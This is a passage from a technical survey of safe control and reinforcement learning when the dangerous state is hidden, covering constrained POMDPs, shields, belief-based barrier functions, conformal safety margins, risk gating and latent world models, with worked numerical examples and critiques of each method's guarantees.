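The recursive limit reduced the reward by almost nothing on the medium RockSample problem and by more than a third on the large one. Some of that loss may come from the search rather than the limit. When Ho and colleagues set the limit so high that it no longer mattered, their planner reached a reward of 15.3 on the medium problem after 1,000 seconds, while two established planners reached 24.0. Their method must track the allowance as well as the belief, so it has more cases to work through. It may also fail to terminate on some problems.

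A robot that plans while it moves may have to act before the search is finished. Planners that handle the limit by penalizing cost are guaranteed to meet it only once the search has converged. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) instead delete actions that fail the constraint from the tree of possible futures, and remove the deleted actions' influence on the estimated value of earlier actions. Whenever the robot has to stop searching, the remaining actions satisfy the constraint in every future the search has examined, but not necessarily in those it has not reached.

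### Learning a policy from experience

Planning requires the transition and observation probabilities. If nobody knows them, the agent can learn from trial runs. Many learning algorithms put a price $\lambda\ge 0$ on each unit of cost and work with the *Lagrangian*,

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^\pi-\lambda\,(V_c^\pi-d).$$

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty weight and adjusting that weight. It raises the weight if the policy exceeds the limit $d$ and lowers it if the policy is below the limit.

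The policy also needs an input of manageable size, because the full history grows with every step. Zaccaria and colleagues replace the history with the last $l$ actions and the last $l+1$ observations. To their knowledge, their learning guarantee is the first for constrained POMDPs to bound both the average lost reward and the average excess cost after a finite number of training rounds.

Their guarantee depends on how quickly old information stops mattering. Take two agents with different beliefs $b_1$ and $b_2$, and give both the same action and the same observation. *Filter stability* means that their new beliefs are closer together by at least a fixed factor:

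$$\mathrm{TV}(b_1',b_2')\le(1-\kappa)\,\mathrm{TV}(b_1,b_2),\qquad 0<\kappa<1 .$$

If the cost per step lies between 0 and 1, the total expected cost that the window model predicts for a policy is then wrong by at most

$$\delta(l)=\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A policy that meets the tighter limit $d-\delta(l)$ in the window model is therefore certain to meet the limit $d$ in the real problem.

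Suppose $\kappa=0.5$, so that each step at least halves the disagreement, and $\gamma=0.9$. The error for a window of $l$ steps is then $200\times 0.5^l$. This is 0.195 for 10 steps and 0.098 for 11, so keeping the error within 0.1 requires $l=11$. If old information fades more slowly, with $\kappa=0.1$, the same limit requires 73 steps. The rice bottle does not meet the condition, so no window is long enough for it.

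Long windows also require a lot of memory, because the algorithm stores a separate entry for every possible window. With five observations and four actions, there are 800,000 windows of length 4 and about $10^{15}$ of length 11. At length 4 and $\kappa=0.5$, the error bound is 12.5, which is larger than the maximum possible total cost of 10, so the guarantee would be useless to the designer.

Zaccaria and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 7 × 7 grid with some unsafe cells. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe cell. It never observes its position, only one of five signals, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", and 10% of the time the signal is random. Its moves are also unreliable. The first three rows below are reference policies that a planner computed from the full model, the first two approximately. The others come from the learning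 algorithm after 10,000 rounds.

| Policy | Reward | Cost (limit 0.692) |
|---|---|---|
| Position hidden, with limit | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Position hidden, no limit | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| Position visible, with limit | 4.162 | 0.692 |
| Learned, window of 0 | 1.599 | 1.374 |
| Learned, window of 2 | 2.750 | 1.023 |
| Learned, window of 4 | 3.329 | 0.929 |

In this grid, not knowing the position reduces the reward more than the safety limit does. Hiding the position lowers the reward by 0.736 when the limit is in place, while adding the limit lowers it by 0.472 when the position is hidden.

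The first two rows also show how $\lambda$ affects which policy scores higher. At $\lambda=0.5$, the policy without a limit scores 3.898 − 0.5 × 1.302 = 3.247, and the policy that meets the limit scores 3.084. At $\lambda=1$, they score 2.596 and 2.742, so the policy that meets the limit scores higher. The two policies tie at $\lambda \approx 0.76$.

Longer windows brought the learned policies closer to the limit, but even with a window of 4 the cost was about a third above it. The figures for the learned policies are averages over all the training rounds, including early ones with poor policies. Zaccaria and colleagues also trained with the original limit, because they did not assume $\kappa$ was known and so could not work out how much to tighten the limit. In a separate test with a window of 3, they tried limits as low as 0.336, which reduced both the cost and the reward.

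The theorem covers the average over training rounds too, but it does not guarantee that the final policy is safe or that the agent behaves safely while it learns. It also uses the expected total, so the problem with the rover remains. Zaccaria and colleagues built the reference policy in the first row by choosing at random, at the start of each run, between a policy that meets the limit and one that exceeds it.

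All these methods assume that somebody can supply the true cost. A planner needs the cost of every state. A learner needs only the cost after each training step, though its finished policy acts only on the window. In the grid, the simulator can easily supply the cost because it knows which cell the agent is in. A robot pouring rice would need a scale under the plate during training. If the training signal is itself a proxy, the guarantee covers only the proxy.

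### When the agent sees the cost only sometimes

In a Monitored MDP, a supervisor or an instrument reveals the reward some of the time and returns a blank otherwise. Research on Monitored MDPs deals with rewards, not cost limits, and mostly assumes that the agent observes the state. To apply it to a hidden-state constraint, a designer would have to treat the cost as a negative reward and replace states with windows or beliefs. The existing guarantees don't cover these changes, but the research shows what goes wrong when feedback has gaps.

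The agent may never look for the missing feedback. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example in which an agent stands in a corridor with a small coin close by on the left and a large coin at the far right. It sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, and pushing the button carries a penalty. Many learning algorithms are optimistic, meaning they assume an untried action is valuable until they see a disappointing reward. An agent using such an algorithm takes the nearby coin, doesn't see its value and so has no reason to change its estimate. It keeps returning to the small coin because the large one is further away and the button seems to bring only a penalty. The best policy is to fetch the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent cannot discover this unless it pushes the button first.

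A safety inspection has the same drawback as the button: it slows the task and earns no reward. An agent that assumes uninspected actions are harmless will not ask for one. Parisi and colleagues therefore separate exploration from the task. Their agent regularly seeks out the state-action pair it has tried least often, regardless of the reward it expects. It does this less often as it gains experience.

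Kazemipour and colleagues combine deliberate exploration with their worst-case rule for rewards that never appear. Their agent has two kinds of episode. In some it earns a bonus for trying to reveal rewards it has never seen. In the others it pursues the task and assumes the worst about any reward still missing. The bonus shrinks as attempts fail. After $n$ failed attempts, the agent's upper estimate of the chance that the next one will succeed is

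$$1-e^{-\beta/n},$$

where $\beta$ sets how sure it wants to be. With $\beta=3$ the estimate is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100.

The test grid had a treasure worth 1, some gold worth 0.1 and a snake worth −10. Several other cells also had a reward of −10, which the agent could never see. The agent learned to reach the treasure while avoiding the snake and the cells with hidden penalties. The earlier algorithm of Parisi and colleagues kept entering those cells because its estimate of their value started out random and was never corrected.

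When the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time, the new agent still found the right policy but needed much longer. This fits a bound that Kazemipour and colleagues prove on the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than the best cautious policy. The bound grows as $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest chance of seeing any reward that is visible at all. They also show, in a simpler setting, that no algorithm can improve much on this dependence. An audit that covers 5% of cases could therefore lead to about 20 times as many poor decisions as one that covers them all. An agent that knew in advance how the monitor worked needed about 30% fewer steps.

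These algorithms keep a separate count for every state, so they learn nothing about one state from another. A neural network can generalise across states, so it may fill gaps in the feedback, correctly or incorrectly. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) simulated a robot that waters plants in a room but sees its rewards only in the left half. A network learned to predict the rewards there, and the robot then watered the plants on the right about as well as those on the left. This problem is unsolvable in the formal theory because the robot never sees the rewards on the right. The network succeeded because plants on the right looked and behaved like plants on the left.

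Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the right half only, with a penalty of 1 for watering a cactus. The cacti looked different from the other plants, but the robot watered them at a similar rate. It had never observed a penalty for doing so.

The remedy was to train 500 networks from different random starting points. Their predictions tended to be similar for familiar plants and to differ for new ones. The robot drew 10 networks at a time and optimised for either the average of the 5 most pessimistic predictions or the single most pessimistic one. In a garden with unfamiliar plants in the unmonitored half, the ordinary robot watered one new type about four times per episode. Both cautious versions cut that to about a fifth, and they watered the familiar plants more often than before.

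This kind of caution depends on the danger looking unfamiliar. If a cactus looked exactly like an ordinary plant, all 500 networks would confidently recommend watering it. The full rice bottle poses the same problem because it looks familiar.

### When only whole runs have a label

Sometimes nobody can score each step for safety, but a person can judge a whole run. After a pour, for example, someone can check the plate for rice and record "safe" or "unsafe". The agent then has to work out which of its actions led to that label.

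A method for this comes from Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*. A network reads the run step by step and gives each step a factor $p_t$ between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the estimated probability that the run was safe:

$$\hat P(\text{safe})=p_0\,p_1\cdots p_{T-1}.$$

Training adjusts the network until these products match the labels. If a run of three steps has factors 1, 0.9 and 0.5, its estimated probability of being safe is 0.45, and most of the risk is attributed to the last step.

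Low and Kumar also tried learning a cost for each step and a limit on the total, but found this less reliable. Labels do not determine the costs and the limit separately, because adding the same amount to the total cost and the limit leaves the prediction unchanged.

Low and Kumar require at least 90% of runs to be safe. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives the problem the same form as an ordinary cost limit:

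$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log p_t\Big]\ge\log 0.9 .$$

By Jensen's inequality, a policy that meets this condition also meets the 90% requirement, provided the network's estimates are correct. However, the version used in training discounts later terms to keep the sum finite. The logarithms are never positive, so discounting them makes the condition easier to satisfy, and a policy that meets the discounted condition may not meet the 90% requirement.

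The experiments used 12 simulated control tasks in which the agent could incur a cost of 1 at each step. A run counted as unsafe if its total cost exceeded 25. The learning algorithm was given neither the costs nor this limit. Its average total cost per run stayed below 25 on all 12 tasks. On HalfCheetah, a task with a simulated running robot, the average was 22.4, and the reward was about 79% of what a standard algorithm achieved when given all the costs. The method that learns a separate cost and limit had an average total cost of 99.7 on the same task. On the eight tasks in the main comparison, the new method needed between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled runs each.

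These averages do not show how many runs were safe, which is what the 90% requirement concerns. On the Walker2d task, the average cost was 24.1 with a standard deviation of 3.9 across training runs, so some of the trained policies probably exceeded 25. The labels were also better than most designers could expect, because they came from a script that added up the true costs. A human judge would make mistakes and might see no more than the agent does.

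The network tends to attribute most of the violation to the steps just after the total passes 25. Those steps turn a safe run into an unsafe one, but the earlier steps that used up the allowance contributed just as much. The policy therefore needs information about how much of the allowance is left, which the current state may not contain. Low and Kumar give the policy a learned summary of the run so far as an extra input. Their earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024), found that a policy without such a summary could not fully comply with a rule that depended on the history.

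A summary of the history cannot add information that the history lacks. Suppose half the bottles are full and the person checking the plate labels every run correctly. On camera, full bottles look the same as the others before the pour, so the policy can learn only that a steep tilt causes a spill half the time. To keep 90% of runs safe, it can tilt steeply in at most one run in five, since half of those runs will spill, and must tilt gently in the rest. Like the rover's limit of 5, the 90% requirement is an average, so a policy can meet it while taking a 50% risk of a spill in some runs.

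## Block unsafe actions using a belief about the hidden state

A safety filter limits the risk of each action rather than the average risk over all runs. The task controller proposes an action, and the filter either allows it or replaces it with a safer one. When the danger is hidden, the filter has to check the action against every state the system might be in, or at least the likely ones.

### Shields

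For example, a robot might be on a strip of floor with four cells. Cell 1 is next to a wall, cell 3 has a charging dock and cell 4 is a stairwell. The robot starts in cell 2 or cell 3 and has no sensor that can distinguish the two. It can move one cell left or right, or try to dock. Moving left from cell 1 leaves it where it is, and docking anywhere except cell 3 breaks the connector.

A *shield* keeps track of the *belief support*, the set of states that are still possible. A set is *winning* if some plan starting from it is certain to avoid harm and reaches the goal with probability 1. A *winning region* is a collection of such sets. The shield allows an action only if every set that could result from it is in the winning region. For this robot, the rule gives the following table.

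| Possible cells now | Left | Right | Dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | leads to 1 or 2, allowed | leads to 3 or 4, blocked | blocked |
| 1 or 2 | leads to 1, allowed | leads to 2 or 3, allowed | blocked |
| 1 | stays in 1, allowed | leads to 2, allowed | blocked |
| 2 | leads to 1, allowed | leads to 3, allowed | blocked |
| 3 | leads to 2, allowed | leads to 4, blocked | allowed |

At the start, the robot is only allowed to move left. A second move left puts it in cell 1 wherever it began, and it can then move right twice and dock. If the robot had a sensor, each possible reading would lead to its own set of cells, and all those sets would have to be winning.

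The shield's decision depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely they are. It would block the first move to the right even if the chance of starting in cell 3 were one in a million. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) use this property in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, where two beliefs with the same support are either both winning or both not winning. The designer therefore has to specify which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The drawback is the same as for the rover with a limit of zero probability, which could never enter the tunnel because its sensor was noisy.

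Finding the winning region is hard because each additional state can double the number of sets. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) completed the proof that deciding whether a safe plan exists is *EXPTIME-complete*, both for avoiding harm and for reaching a goal. This means an algorithm can always answer the question in exponential time, but no algorithm can do so in polynomial time for every model. The plan may also need a memory that grows exponentially with the number of states. If a small probability of failure is allowed and the run has no time limit, the general problem is undecidable. *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Majumdar, 2012) shows that the difficulty remains when sensors report everything but are sometimes wrong.

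Junges and colleagues make the search practical by not requiring it to find every winning set. Their program starts from sets that have already reached the goal, searches for simple safe plans that lead into them, adds the sets where those plans begin, and repeats. It may miss some winning sets, which makes the shield block some safe actions, but it never includes a set that is not winning.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) added such shields to the deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time. They used six grid problems, such as escaping a faster robot with a limited field of view. The table gives one algorithm's average number of violations across the six problems. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation in each.

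| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed abruptly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The agents also made unsafe choices when they received the belief support as an extra input but had no shield. The support describes where the agent may be, but the agent still has to learn which actions are dangerous from there, usually by trying them. Shields often sped up learning as well. In a maze of traps, an agent taking random actions crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the exit after about 47 with one.

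The zeros in the table confirm that the shield worked as the theory predicts. Carr and colleagues computed each shield from the same model that generated the episodes, so the zeros are not evidence of how a shield would perform on a real robot.

A shield does not guarantee that the agent finishes its task. The robot on the strip could shuttle between "2 or 3" and "1 or 2" forever without breaking a rule. Carr and colleagues prove that an agent which keeps trying every allowed action will eventually reach the goal, but they give no limit on the number of steps. In the problem with the faster robot, random actions under a shield succeeded only 8% of the time.

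### Barrier functions on a belief

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so most robots have no finite list of states to track. Control engineers often use a *barrier function* instead. This is a score $h(x)$ that is positive when state $x$ is safe and zero at the edge of danger, for example the distance to an obstacle. The filter limits how fast the score may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\gamma\,h(x).$$

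With $\gamma=0.5$ per second, a robot 2 m from the obstacle may approach it at up to 1 m/s, and a robot 20 cm away at up to 10 cm/s. The permitted speed shrinks in proportion to the distance, so the robot never reaches the obstacle. At each moment, the filter selects the control input closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy the condition.

If the robot's position is hidden, its score is hidden too. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) therefore applies the barrier condition to a belief, represented by thousands of *particles* that are each a possible state. Between measurements, a program moves every particle as the robot might have moved. When a measurement arrives, the program drops particles that fit it badly and duplicates those that fit it well. The filter then sets aside the most dangerous particles, up to a tolerated share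 $\delta$, and looks for a single control input that satisfies the condition for all the others. With 8,000 particles and $\delta=1\%$, the input must satisfy it for 7,921 of them.

Random disturbances could still push the robot over the edge, so Vahs and colleagues use a stricter condition. They work with $B=1/h$, which grows without limit as the score approaches zero, and require

$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial x}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\frac12\operatorname{tr}\!\Big[\sigma^{\top}\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial x^2}\,\sigma\Big]\le\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

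Here $f$ is how the state changes by itself, $g(x)u$ is the effect of the control input $u$, and $\sigma$ is the size of the disturbances. The left side is the expected rate at which $B$ rises. The function $\alpha$ increases with the score and is zero when the score is zero. Without disturbances, and with $\alpha(h)=h$, a robot 1 m away may approach at up to 1 m/s, but a robot 10 cm away may approach at only 1 mm/s.

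Vahs and colleagues designed the filter for *reach-avoid* POMDPs, in which the robot has to reach a goal with one given probability and stay out of unsafe areas with another. The filter alone is not enough, because it stops the robot when it is too unsure of its position to pass an unsafe area, and the robot may learn nothing more by standing still. They therefore added a controller that steers the robot toward informative measurements, trained by reinforcement learning to shrink the region that contains the robot with 99% probability. In one simulated problem, the robot could measure only its distance to an antenna, and the measurements were more precise in some places than in others. They ran each combination of controllers 100 times.

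| Controllers | Stayed safe | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeking only | 37% | 53% | 33% |
| Goal-seeking and filter | 98% | 5% | 5% |
| Goal-seeking and information-gathering | 41% | 97% | 40% |
| All three | 98% | 95% | 95% |

The formal guarantee is much weaker than the 98% in the table. It gives a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of staying safe from one measurement to the next, and so at least $(1-\delta)^M$ over $M$ measurements. A 10-second run with five measurements a second has 50 measurements, so a $\delta$ of 1% guarantees only $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. A designer who wants 95% for the whole run must set $\delta$ to $1-0.95^{1/50}$, about 0.1%. The paper's formula for this step contains an error and would give a $\delta$ of 5.8%, which guarantees only a 5% probability of staying safe for the whole run.

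The proof also assumes that a suitable control input always exists and that a new measurement never makes an acceptable belief unacceptable. The second assumption is strong, because one reading raised the rover's belief in rocks from 0.5 to 0.8, and a robot can likewise discover that it has probably been in danger for some time. Vahs and colleagues did not see this happen in their tests.

### Margins from measured errors

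The particles come from a model of the robot and its sensors, so if the sensors are worse than modeled, the guarantee is wrong. *Conformal prediction* starts from measured errors instead. Jahanshahi and Chen (August 2026) use it in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* to build a safety margin for a vehicle that steers by an estimate of its position and velocity.

The method starts with calibration runs in which an instrument or simulator records the true state. Each run contributes one number, the largest error that the estimate reached at any sampling time. With 500 runs and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$ of 5%, the error bound is the 476th smallest of these numbers, since $\lceil 501\times0.95\rceil=476$. If the next run is *exchangeable* with the calibration runs, meaning that it could equally well have been any of them, its largest error stays within this bound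 with probability at least 95%. In the paper's simulation, the bound was 0.0742 and the obstacles had radius 2. The filter enlarges the obstacles by the bound plus a small margin for error growth between samples.

A program then computes a *barrier-value function* $B(\hat x,t)$ for each estimated state $\hat x$ and time $t$. It is the smallest discounted margin that the best control can secure up to the end of a fixed period, against the worst disturbances allowed. At run time the filter enforces the same kind of rate limit as before, now on $B$:

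$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial t}+\min_{\hat d}\,\nabla B\cdot\hat f(\hat x,u,\hat d)+\gamma B\ge0,$$

where $\hat f$ describes how the estimate changes and $\hat d$ is the disturbance to it.

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the true state stays safe at every instant of the period. In the simulation, that probability is at least 95% over five seconds. The guarantee requires that the true state and the estimate both start in their safe sets, that the filter always finds an acceptable input, and that the assumed limits on disturbances and error growth are correct. The calibration runs must also come from the same controller and filter, because the errors may differ if the vehicle takes other routes. The guarantee does not extend past the five seconds, so a one-minute mission needs one-minute calibration runs.

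The 95% is also an average over runs. Suppose the robot arm's estimator always reports "empty", and 20 of its 500 calibration bottles are full. The error is 0 in 480 runs and 1 in the other 20, so the 476th smallest error is 0 and the margin is zero. The filter then lets the arm tilt every bottle steeply, which spills rice from every full one. The guarantee still holds because 96% of the runs are safe. At 99%, the method uses the 496th smallest error, which is 1, so the margin covers both empty and full bottles and the filter blocks all steep tilts.

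### Predicting the risk without a belief

*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) avoids belief updates, which take time and need a model. A network uses a summary of recent observations and actions to predict the risk of a violation soon after each candidate action. The controller discards actions with a predicted risk above a threshold, 0.25 in the main experiments. If no action is left, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

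Among the remaining actions, the choice depends on both value and risk. Several networks estimate the value of each action, and the controller mixes the highest estimate $Q^+$ with the lowest, $Q^-$, according to the predicted risk $\hat\rho$:

$$Q^{\text{gate}}=(1-\hat\rho)\,Q^+ +\hat\rho\,Q^- .$$

If the estimates for an action range from 4 to 10, its value is 9.4 at a risk of 0.1 and 8.8 at a risk of 0.2.

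Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, where unannounced meals and the delayed effect of insulin are hidden. Each cohort had 10 patients. The table shows results for adults over 14 days under a standard feedback controller (PID), a reinforcement learner with safety measures (Safe-PPO) and a planner that uses beliefs.

| Method | Time in target range | Time with low blood sugar | Computing time |
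|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gate | 82.0% | 4.2% | 144 s |
| PID | 80.4% | 9.7% | 81 s |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0% | 1.9% | 77 s |
| Belief planner | 74.4% | 11.6% | 1,351 s |

The risk gate was over nine times as fast as the belief planner and did better on both measures. Its lead over PID in time in range is small compared with the variation between patients, which had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points for the risk gate and almost 19 for PID. Safe-PPO did better than the risk gate on low blood sugar, which can quickly become dangerous. Adolescents spent 11.2% of the time with low blood sugar under the risk gate and 10.0% under the belief planner.

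The method does not offer the kind of safety guarantee that a shield or a conformal margin does, and its fallback can choose an action above the risk threshold. Liu and colleagues compared the predicted risk with the risk calculated from the next glucose reading, and the two fell on the same side of the threshold 98% of the time. But they calculated the second value with the controller's own risk formula, so the check shows that the network predicts the formula's output well but does not test how well the formula measures harm to a patient.

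### Acting with no observations at all

When the sensor fails, the filter has no observations to update its belief with. Laine, Chiu and Tomlin (2020), in *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*, ask from which states a system could still stay safe. They model this as a game in which the system commits to a whole trajectory in advance, and the unobserved object then moves in whatever way is worst for the system. The system commits first because it cannot react to an object it cannot see. The states from which the system wins form the *eyes-closed safety kernel*.

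For example, a delivery robot that travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs two seconds and 2 m to stop. A pedestrian ahead who walks at 1.5 m/s at most could cover 3 m in that time. If harm means contact while the robot is moving, the robot is in the kernel as long as the pedestrian is more than 5 m away. At 1 m/s, a distance of 2 m is enough, so slowing down before a blind corner makes more positions safe. At 2 m/s and 12 m away, the robot could drive for two seconds without seeing the pedestrian before it had to brake.

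While the sensors work and the robot is inside the kernel, the ordinary controller operates without restriction. The precomputed plan takes over if the robot loses sight of the pedestrian or leaves the kernel. Laine and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that may lose track of a moving obstacle.

The kernel depends on the limits assumed for the hidden object. For example, if the person ahead is running at 4 m/s, the delivery robot needs 10 m instead of 5 m. The arm holding the rice bottle is always in the eyes-closed situation when it has only the colour camera.

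### Collision avoidance between aircraft

Aircraft avoiding a collision face the same problem with much less time to act. The other aircraft's exact position and intentions are hidden. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration as a successor to TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) models one of its three test problems on ACAS X and uses it to study planning under a limit on the probability of failure.

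Their planner computes the immediate risk of an action in the same way as an expected cost, by adding up the probabilities of the states in which the action fails. Suppose the other aircraft will pass above with probability 0.7, at the same height with probability 0.2 and below with probability 0.1. Climbing then has a risk of 70%, staying level 20% and descending 10%. A shield would block all three actions even though the aircraft has to take one of them, while a rule based on probabilities can pick the descent because it has the lowest risk.

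An action that is safe now may lead to a failure later, so the planner adds a learned estimate of future risk. If $p$ is the immediate risk and $p'$ the later one, the total is $p+\eta(1-p)p'$, where $\eta$ sets the weight of future risk. With $\eta=1$, an immediate risk of 2% and a later risk of 5% give a total of 6.9%. The formula assumes that the two failures are independent, which is doubtful when the same hidden fact could cause both. If half of all bottles are full and the plan includes two steep tilts, the formula gives 75%, although only half of the runs can end in a spill. Here the formula overestimates the risk, but an $\eta$ below 1 lowers the estimate.

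If the designer's limit rules out every action, the planner adjusts the limit for that belief so that the search can continue. This makes sense for aircraft, because doing nothing is also an action, but it makes the limit a target rather than a guarantee. The learned estimate is also only as good as the simulated encounters it was learned from.

In many encounters, better observations would help more than a cleverer rule. Many aircraft already broadcast their position through ADS-B Out, and other aircraft can receive it through ADS-B In. After a fatal midair collision in January 2025, members of the US House and Senate agreed in November 2026 to require ADS-B In, but they were still negotiating over military aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). By 7 December the bill covered every aircraft that has to broadcast, including military ones (Daleo, 2026, *Congress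 Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*). ADS-B In would still not detect an aircraft that is not broadcasting.

### When the assumptions are wrong

A correctly implemented shield can still approve a harmful action if its model of the environment is wrong. Suppose the floor under the docking robot is slippery, and one in ten moves to the right carries it two cells instead of one, but the designer's model omits this. The shield still approves moving right twice from cell 1 and calculates the risk as zero. The robot actually ends up in the stairwell if either move slips, which has a probability of $1-0.9^2$, or 19%.

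Once the model includes the slip, the shield finds no plan. From cell 1, a move to the right leads to "2 or 3", where the robot can't safely dock or move right, and going back left only repeats the problem. The designer can see from the corrected model that the robot needs a position sensor.

Carr and colleagues prove which modelling errors a shield can tolerate. If the shield only has to prevent harm, its model may include transitions that never happen but must not omit any that do. A designer who is unsure whether the floor is slippery should therefore include the slip and accept that the shield will block more moves. If the shield also has to keep the goal within reach, the list of possible transitions must be exactly right, because a plan for reaching the goal might rely on a transition that never happens.

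This remedy works only for possibilities someone has thought of. If no particle represents a full bottle, all 8,000 particles pass the barrier condition. Conformal margins have the same weakness when the calibration runs contain no full bottles, and adding more runs of the same kind does not help. The designer has to create the missing conditions, by wetting the floor or filling the bottle, and check the result with an independent measurement. A few dozen such trials can expose a common failure but cannot establish a very low failure rate, since even 50 trials without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of nearly 6%.

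## Check that a learned model represents the danger at all

A hand-built model has an explicit list of states, so a designer who forgot to include a full bottle can add it. Many robots now use a *world model* instead, a neural network that learns its own description of the world from camera images. Its learned state may not represent whether a bottle is full, and the designer has no list to check for the omission.

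Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter on such a model and used it to stop a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. An encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers, the *latent state* $z$. A transition function predicts the next latent state $z'$ after an action $a$. A classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on labelled images, is negative when the latent state looks like a failure. From these parts, the filter learns a value

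$$V(z)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\},$$

which is the worst score still to come if the robot does its best to avoid failure. When a proposed action would lead to too low a value, a fallback policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest value.

Every term in this formula depends on the latent state, so the filter can avoid only failures that the latent state represents. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that the current observation is enough to identify a failure. The failure labels in *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) cover only visible failures.

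### A pan of wax and an opaque bottle

Kim and colleagues used the pan of wax to test an estimation gap, where the observations do not show whether the system is currently violating the constraint. They used the opaque bottle to test a prediction gap, where the observations show a failure only after it has happened.

For the wax task, the arm had a colour camera and an infrared camera, and people steered it through 180 lifts of the pan for training data. A program labelled a moment unsafe when the infrared image showed an average wax temperature above the 72°C limit. In the test, the task controller left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it in time. A filter with both cameras did so in all 20 trials, while one with only the colour camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20.

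The colour-only filter often intervened early, but its fallback policy left the pan on the hotplate. Kim and colleagues reproduced this kind of failure in a simulation where a vehicle starts inside a hot zone. The colour images show overheating only after the vehicle leaves the zone. A filter that also had infrared images learned to drive out before the vehicle overheated. The colour-only filter learned to stop inside the zone, where the vehicle overheats but the colour images never show it.

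For the rice task, the training data consisted of 650 pouring and tilting motions, half of them with an empty bottle, and a run counted as a failure if more than five grains visibly left the bottle. One model used only the colour camera, and another also used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger. A policy trained to spill then proposed short sequences of actions, or *chunks*, and each model predicted the probability of a spill. No filter intervened. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model gave a probability below 20% for more than half of the chunks that caused a spill, while the model with touch did so for only one such chunk.

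### Measuring what an observation reveals

A designer can look for an estimation gap before deployment by measuring how much an observation $X$ reveals about the safety label $Y$. The uncertainty about the label is its entropy, $H(Y)=-\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$. The *mutual information* is the amount by which the observation reduces that uncertainty on average:

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X).$$

Nobody knows the true probability of each label given a camera image. Kim and colleagues therefore train a simple classifier $Q(Y\mid X)$ on the encoder's output and measure its average loss on new data, $H(P,Q)=-\mathbb{E}[\log Q(Y\mid X)]$. This loss equals $H(Y\mid X)$ plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's. The divergence is never negative, so

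$$I(Y;X)\ge H(Y)-H(P,Q).$$

Dividing the right-hand side by $H(Y)$ gives a score that is 1 if the classifier determines the label with certainty and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the overall share of unsafe moments. The table shows the results for the wax.

| Measure | Colour camera | Infrared camera | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information score | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
| Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
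| Balanced accuracy | 0.626 | 0.983 | 0.988 |

Plain accuracy makes the colour camera look almost as good as the infrared one because most moments are safe. If 10% of moments are unsafe, a program that always answers "safe" has an accuracy of 90% and an information score of 0. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe moments, is 50%, which also exposes the problem.

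The information score is a lower bound. A low score may mean that the image lacks the information, that the encoder dropped it, or that the classifier was too simple to find it.

A high score does not rule out a prediction gap. On the rice task the colour camera scored 0.962, because spilled rice is easy to see. Kim and colleagues added a second test, in which the model receives three steps of history and predicts the safety of the next 16 steps without further observations. Overall accuracy was again misleading, at about 98% both with and without touch. When the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right 75% of the time. On the wax task, the colour-only model was right 83% of the time, but always answering "safe" would have been right about 90% of the time, because only about 10% of the samples were unsafe. Most of the model's errors were false alarms. In one example it wrongly predicted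 that lifting the pan would lead to overheating, which may help explain why its fallback policy seldom lifted the pan.

### What training and calibration can repair

The remedy for the wax was *privileged supervision*, which uses an extra sensor only in training. The model received colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the colour camera. The encoder's information score was still only 0.15, since training cannot add temperature information to a colour image. However, the model predicted the effects of actions better. Its F1 score, which accounts for both kinds of error, rose from 0.899 to 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model that received infrared images.

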